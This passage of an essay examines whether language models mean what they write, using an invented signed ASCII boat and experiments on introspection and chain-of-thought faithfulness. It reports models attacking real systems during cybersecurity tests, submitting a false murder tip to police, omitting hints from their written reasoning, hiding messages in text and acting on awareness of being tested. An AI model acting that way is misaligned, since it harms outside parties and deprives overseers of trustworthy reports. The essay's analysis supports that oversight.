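The boat is similar to the message to the nurse. People who know ASCII art will take "jgs" as credit to Stark, and they will be reading the letters correctly, even if nothing in the network amounted to an intention to credit her. Because the letters can give credit without that intention, they are poor evidence of it. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Stone and Stojnić, separate what a model's words mean from what the model means by them.

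Stone and Stojnić doubt that current chatbots have communicative intentions. They argue that training rewards a chatbot for producing text that people prefer, not for getting a particular message across. They add that an intention commits a person to a course of action, and they see no clear sign of such a commitment in how chatbots select text. The argument about rewards is weaker than it looks, because a network could represent a message if doing so helped it write text that people prefer.

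Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one exception that matters for the boat. They say a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. If the model has reproduced one of Stark's boats almost exactly, "jgs" may still be her signature, as it would be on a photocopy. If the boat is new, the model has copied her signature without the work she signed.

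### Who vouches for the drawing?

Even if a model's words are meaningful, someone may still have to vouch for them. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that a person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it. Other people can remember whether the claim was true, ask how the person knows, and trust them more or less next time. The essay holds that nobody stakes a reputation on model text, which is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think that such text isn't testimony, though people can still learn from it.

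The argument applies well to signatures. Stark's initials let people trace a drawing to her and judge her by it. When the user asks the model about the letters, it can answer, but not as the person who made the claim. People do keep track of which models are reliable, so reputation isn't entirely missing, but the model in the signature case risks nothing on this particular boat.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* is mainly aimed at people who publish model text as their own, and it says that the text isn't their testimony either. That seems too strong for someone who checks the text first. A person who reads and signs a letter drafted by a solicitor has vouched for what it says. If a chatbot ends a letter with the user's name, the name becomes the user's signature when the user approves and sends the letter. Similarly, a user who prints the boat on cards and calls it original is vouching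 for its originality.

Readers usually infer a writer's intentions from the text, which is riskier when the writer is a model. Norelli and Bronstein (2025) showed in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* that a model can produce a fluent text on one subject that hides an unrelated message, so a text can seem sincere when nobody meant what it appears to say. Researchers therefore need evidence from a model's hidden states to find out whether it intended a word.

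### The model that disowned "bread"

Lindsey looked for such evidence in Claude by injecting concepts into its hidden states. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, and asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically answered that it was an accident.

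In other trials, he injected the concept of bread into the hidden states for the sentence, before the inserted answer. The visible text was the same, but Claude now accepted "bread" as intentional. It also made up a reason for having thought of bread, but soon backed away from that reason because it was odd.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. To check that a disturbance alone didn't explain the result, he injected concepts that didn't match the inserted word. Injecting the matching concept after the answer, while the model was being asked whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten what it read. The results suggest that Claude judges whether a word was its own partly from hidden states that came before it.

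This ability is far from dependable. The injection worked only in some layers, the best of them slightly past the middle of the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and other models showed it less. Lindsey used few versions of the prompt, and he calls the introspective abilities in his paper "highly unreliable", with failures still the norm. (The 20% success rate described earlier comes from a different test.)

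The model was also wrong in the trials with the injection, because it claimed a word that Lindsey had written. The Swedish speakers who accepted a colour name they hadn't said made a similar mistake.

Lindsey says the earlier hidden states contain the model's "intentions", meaning its predictions of what it will say next. But expecting a word isn't the same as intending it. Someone who knows a friend well may expect her to order tea without intending her to. The injection may only have made "bread" less surprising. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a related question about tests in which models detect injected concepts, namely whether a model represents its own state or only reacts to something irregular and then reports it.

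### Text a model reads and text it writes

A common objection to talk of a model's intentions is that the model can't tell text it reads from text it writes. A post by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that the network handles both in the same way, predicting the user's next word just as it predicts the assistant's. The labels that mark who is speaking are only more text. When a commenter objected that models can often pick out their own side of a transcript, the author replied that models can recognise text that sounds like theirs. A person in a conversation, by contrast, doesn't need to compare styles to know that she is talking.

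The post does mention that a model could tell the difference by comparing its earlier probabilities with the text that followed. Lindsey thinks Claude does something close to this with "bread". His experiment therefore fits the post's description of how models work but counts against the stronger claim that they can't tell the difference at all.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found further evidence in open models. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token with its entropy,

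H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

where p(i) is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and higher if the probability is spread over many. In the invented example of the boat, it is about 1.25 after the last wave and 0.17 after "j", counting "anything else" as one option.

The researchers had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it read its own answers and those of the others. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama-3.1-70B that hadn't been trained as an assistant didn't show the effect. So although a network runs the same computation on all text, the result can depend on whether the text is its own.

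This doesn't prove that the models represent themselves as authors. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to hidden states that track how surprising each new token is. If another writer produced exactly what the model would have written, the model might well treat that text as its own.

They also tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could report that someone else had written the start of its answer. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, began its answer with "Haggis is", and afterwards asked whether that start had been inserted. Across five topics, it gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 to "prefilled", the correct answer. They then replaced the stored numbers for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the other. The replacement lowered the probability even when they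 made it after the model had finished the answer it was judging.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the swap also changed the numbers that represent what the user asked for. An answer about haggis fits a request about haggis, so the model may have been checking whether the answer fit the question. The test used one model and simple prompts, and the researchers chose the five topics because the model reliably detected the insertion with those topics.

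A similar test on the boat could easily mislead. If researchers added "jgs" to a drawing that the model would have ended at the last wave, then asked whether it had meant to write the letters, it might say yes because boats like this often end that way. It might also deny meaning to write initials that it had written, since in the invented example it gave a gap followed by "jgs" only a 21% chance. Either answer might show only how well the letters matched the model's predictions, and a model can predict "jgs" under a boat without meaning to credit anyone.

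## What an output can show about the reasoning behind it

Several processes in the network could have put "jgs" under the boat. Linguists and psychologists face a similar problem with people, because they have to infer what someone knows from what that person says and does.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a person's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, how the person uses it on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who gets distracted may produce an ungrammatical sentence despite knowing the grammar.

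In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf point out that performance does not always reflect ability. A student may do well on a test by cheating, or know the subject and fail because of anxiety. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people. Researchers who study language models often ask whether a good score hides a lack of ability, but rarely whether a bad score hides an ability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid treating models as if they were human.

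The psychologist Chaz Firestone makes a similar argument about image recognition in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He thinks comparisons between people and machines are fair only if superficial constraints affect both equally. For example, a program that must choose from a fixed list of labels can't answer that a picture shows only noise, but a person can.

A comparison can also be unfair by assuming too much about people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Premise 4 of the argument from lack of foresight seems to have this problem, since Levelt's speakers corrected fewer than half of the colours they named wrongly. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests two ways to be more consistent. If there is evidence that something,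 such as competing processes in the network, interfered with a model's performance, researchers can discount some of its errors as they do for people. Or, if human performance is closer to human competence than linguists usually assume, they can count the errors of both people and models.

It is less clear what would count as a model's competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a network gives to pieces of text as competence, and the model's answers to prompts as performance. On this view, an unlucky pick by the sampling program would be an error of performance. But in the invented example, "j" was the most likely token after the gap, so the initials would reflect the network's probabilities.

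Defenders can misuse the distinction by calling every mistake a performance error. Their claim is testable only if they name the constraint that caused the mistake and predict that removing it will make the mistake rarer. For instance, they might say that the model wrote "jgs" because it answered immediately. That defence would fail if the model still signed 30% of its boats after reasoning in writing.

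### Block's conversation machine

Good performance can also mislead us about the reasoning behind it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each later remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far.

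Block imagines a machine that takes its replies from a table its programmers prepared in advance. Talking to it would be like talking to an intelligent person, but Block argues that it has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also treats the machine as unintelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. Whichever view is right, any single good reply could have come from the table.

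No real model could store whole conversations in this way. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁴¹⁰, different texts of 300 tokens. Even if only a tiny fraction of them made sense, the table wouldn't fit on any computer. A model that handles many new requests must therefore do something other than look up complete replies.

But a model can easily memorise one boat, or one sentence about what "jgs" stands for, so its correct explanation of the initials is weak evidence that it reasoned about them, even after producing them. The model did connect the initials to this drawing by saying that the boat might be a copy. That goes a little beyond recalling a fact about Stark, but people often write that about drawings with someone else's initials on them.

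### Three hypotheses about one boat

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much the initials should change anyone's mind. Suppose there are three possibilities, all equally likely at first. The model did no reasoning about the drawing, it reasoned about the picture but not the initials, or it reasoned about both. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after an observation E:

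P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / Σⱼ P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)

Suppose also that the initials appear in 30% of boats if the model doesn't reason about the initials, whether or not it reasons about the picture, and in 5% if it does reason about the initials. The 5% allows for failed checks and unlucky sampling. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel. Summing over all three hypotheses in the denominator, the probability that the model reasoned about both the picture and the initials is 0.05 / (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.05), or about 8%.

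| Hypothesis | At first | If the boat has initials | If it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning about the drawing | 33% | 46% | 30% |
| Reasoning about the picture only | 33% | 46% | 30% |
| Reasoning about the picture and the initials | 33% | 8% | 40% |

The initials count strongly against the hypothesis that the model reasoned about everything, including them. But the argument from lack of foresight depends on deciding between no reasoning and reasoning about the picture only, and the initials don't help with that because they were equally likely under both. A boat without initials would also be weak evidence, raising the probability of a full check only from 33% to 40%.

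A critic could question the assumption that thinking about the picture makes no difference to the initials. A model that designs its own sail and hull might be less likely to draw in Stark's style. In the earlier invented numbers, boats in other styles had initials only 10% of the time. If reasoning about the picture always led to a boat in another style, seeing "jgs" would leave the hypotheses at 67%, 22% and 11%, and the initials would favour no reasoning by three to one. That would support the critic's view, but it would be far from proof.

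Parts of the drawing other than the initials can help to separate the two. Suppose the user asked for wind from the left, and the sail, the flag and the smoke from a small chimney all blow to the right. If a consistent picture like this has an 80% chance when the model reasons about the picture and a 20% chance when it doesn't, then given both the initials and the wind, the most likely hypothesis is that the model reasoned only about the picture, at 71%. The probability that it did no reasoning falls to 18%. This calculation assumes that the wind and the initials are independent under each hypothesis.

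How the boat came to anyone's attention also matters, because people share strange outputs online more often than ordinary ones. If a thousand users ask for an original boat, a model that reasons about initials but slips 5% of the time will still put them on about fifty. Whichever hypothesis is true, someone will almost certainly have a signed boat to post, so seeing one is hardly evidence for either.

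### Other explanations of the initials

The model may have known whose initials these are without knowing that initials under a drawing give credit. Its later explanation makes this unlikely in the signature case.

The model might also have thought a signature was part of the request. If the user had pasted in three signed drawings as examples, a model that reasoned carefully about the style might have concluded that the boat drawing should end with initials too. This explanation is weak in the signature case, because the user gave no examples and asked for something original, but it could easily apply to similar cases that people post without the full conversation.

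The model may also have considered the problem and accepted it. If the network represented the boat as Stark's, writing "jgs" followed the etiquette of text art, and the mistake was to offer a copy. A considerate person would then have told the user that the boat was hers. The model didn't, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the rule about credit conflicts here with the rule about originality, and a model that followed only one of them could still have been reasoning.

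Finally, the sampling program may have picked an unlikely token. Suppose the network had given "j" a probability of only 0.02 after the gap, instead of 0.55. About eight boats in a thousand would still have had initials, because "gs" almost always follows "j" there. A user who got one of those boats would have been unlucky, since the model's preferences would have been nearly right.

### Does written reasoning settle it?

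If the model had reasoned in writing before it drew, a user could search that reasoning for a mention of the initials. Researchers have tested how well such written reasoning matches what influences a model's answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a particular answer. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. The models often followed these cues but justified their answers on other grounds. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer in line with the cue, only one mentioned the cue.

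Those models had no special training in written reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on two models that had this training. They asked the same questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. It did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

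These percentages measure how often a model mentioned one thing the researchers knew had influenced it, so they don't show that the rest of the written reasoning was false or useless. In the boat's case, the network may still have registered the initials even if the written reasoning never mentions them. More recent evidence is mixed. In 2026, as described earlier, researchers found that many written steps had little effect on the answers to maths questions, while others found that models' explanations help people predict what the models will do.

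A case from 2026 shows how misleading a model's stated reason can be. In cybersecurity tests that summer, Claude models gained access to real computer systems they were not supposed to enter. Anthropic later studied a transcript in which one of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Its input contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of causing real harm but still attacked.

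If the model's belief that it was in a simulation had allowed the attacks, weakening that belief should have made them less likely. The test therefore suggests that the stated reason had little effect on the attacks, at least in that transcript, but it doesn't prove that the model knew the truth all along. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had earlier suggested motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence so that it can keep an earlier belief.

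Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Anthropic tries not to train on models' chains of thought because doing so could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its runs.

Researchers can apply the same kind of editing to the boat. Suppose the model writes that an original shouldn't carry anyone's initials, then draws an unsigned boat. It might have left off the initials anyway. To find out, researchers could have the model redraw the boat many times, with and without that sentence, and compare how often the initials appear. If they appear in 2% of boats with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence made a difference. If the rate is 2% both times, the sentence may only describe something the network would have done without it, or the network may have reached the same judgement in its hidden states.

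### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages had a tip form, where the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

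The tip reached the police website but was marked as spam, so detectives never received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists, among other problems, cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The company judges that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

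As in the signature case, the text suited the place where the model put it but shouldn't have been there. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's observation that the website contained no description of the perpetrator. The model also asked the police to contact it, but left the fields for its name and contact details empty. Both details suggest that it was following the usual wording of a tip without checking whether it made sense here. But the model did use the street name, so it took at least some of the page into account.

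The empty fields are harder to interpret. The model may have left them blank because Anthropic had told it never to enter personal data, or because it had no name or telephone number to give. If it was obeying the instruction, that rule influenced what it did, but the most serious problem, sending false information to a murder investigation, did not stop it.

Anthropic's instructions also prohibited logging in, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. A model told to perform example tasks could think that filling in the form was its task. It is therefore much more plausible here than in the signature case that the model thought someone had asked for the output. An unlucky token could have started the model writing the tip, but it is a less likely explanation of the whole tip, which consists of several sentences and a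 decision to submit them.

In Anthropic's interpretation, Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though the company adds that its view of these cases may change with further analysis. This interpretation is about Claude's purpose and doesn't settle what else the network represented. Claude might have submitted the form even though the network represented that real detectives could read it, or the network might never have connected the form with any reader.

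The news reports quote the tip but no reasoning the model wrote before it, and they don't describe anyone asking the model about it afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 could very probably explain why sending a false tip to the police is wrong but, as with the initials, that wouldn't show that it had considered the problem at the time.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The simplest test is to repeat the request. If a model drew ten boats and three had initials, the probability that it usually reasons about both the picture and the initials would fall from 33% to about 2%. If none had initials, it would rise to 91%. These figures use the same assumptions as the table, but treat the hypotheses as claims about how the model usually works. Repeating the request also shows how often a model does something, which a single output can't show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK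 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

Counting initials still can't show whether the model reasoned only about the picture or didn't reason at all, however many boats it draws. It also can't show whether the model checks the initials or has been trained to leave them all out. Researchers have to change the prompt to find that out.

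Researchers could invent a mark that no training text explains. For example, they could give the model five example drawings with a small "q" in the corner, then ask for a boat that it hasn't traced from another picture. In some conversations, the prompt would also explain what the "q" means. The table shows what three simple kinds of model would do.

| What the prompt says about "q" | Copies the examples | Leaves out all stray letters | Checks the mark against the request |
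|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Writes "q" | No "q" | Probably writes "q" |
| It means the drawing is traced | Writes "q" | No "q" | No "q" |
| It means the drawing is not traced | Writes "q" | No "q" | Writes "q" |

Only a model that uses the meaning of the mark would change its behaviour between the last two rows. Because the rule is new, the model can't have memorised the right answer, which removes most of the worry about Block's machine. The explanation draws attention to the mark, much as the user's question drew attention to "jgs". Researchers could reduce this problem by putting the explanation in the middle of a long list of rules about things such as width and spacing.

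Even a clear result would show only that the rule affected the drawing. To find out how, researchers need the probes and interventions described earlier. Anthropic says it is combining both approaches to study the cybersecurity incidents, rerunning the models with targeted changes to their environment and inspecting their internal states with interpretability methods.

Finding a relevant internal state doesn't show how much it affects what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic scores transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs inside the network that a model is treating a situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the signs are connected to a concrete choice the model makes, and 43% of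 the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high.

Anthropic could also test the police tip by changing what the model reads on an offline copy of the page. It could run Claude Haiku 4.5 a few hundred times with a note beside the form that detectives read every tip, and a few hundred times with a note that the form is a demonstration and sends nothing. If the model submitted false tips in 30% of runs with the demonstration note and 2% with the detective note, that would show it can use information about the reader when the page includes it. The original failure would then look more like a failure to connect the form with its readers than indifference to the harm. If the rate were 30% with either note, "example content" would be a much weaker explanation, because the model would be submitting false tips even after reading that detectives would see them.
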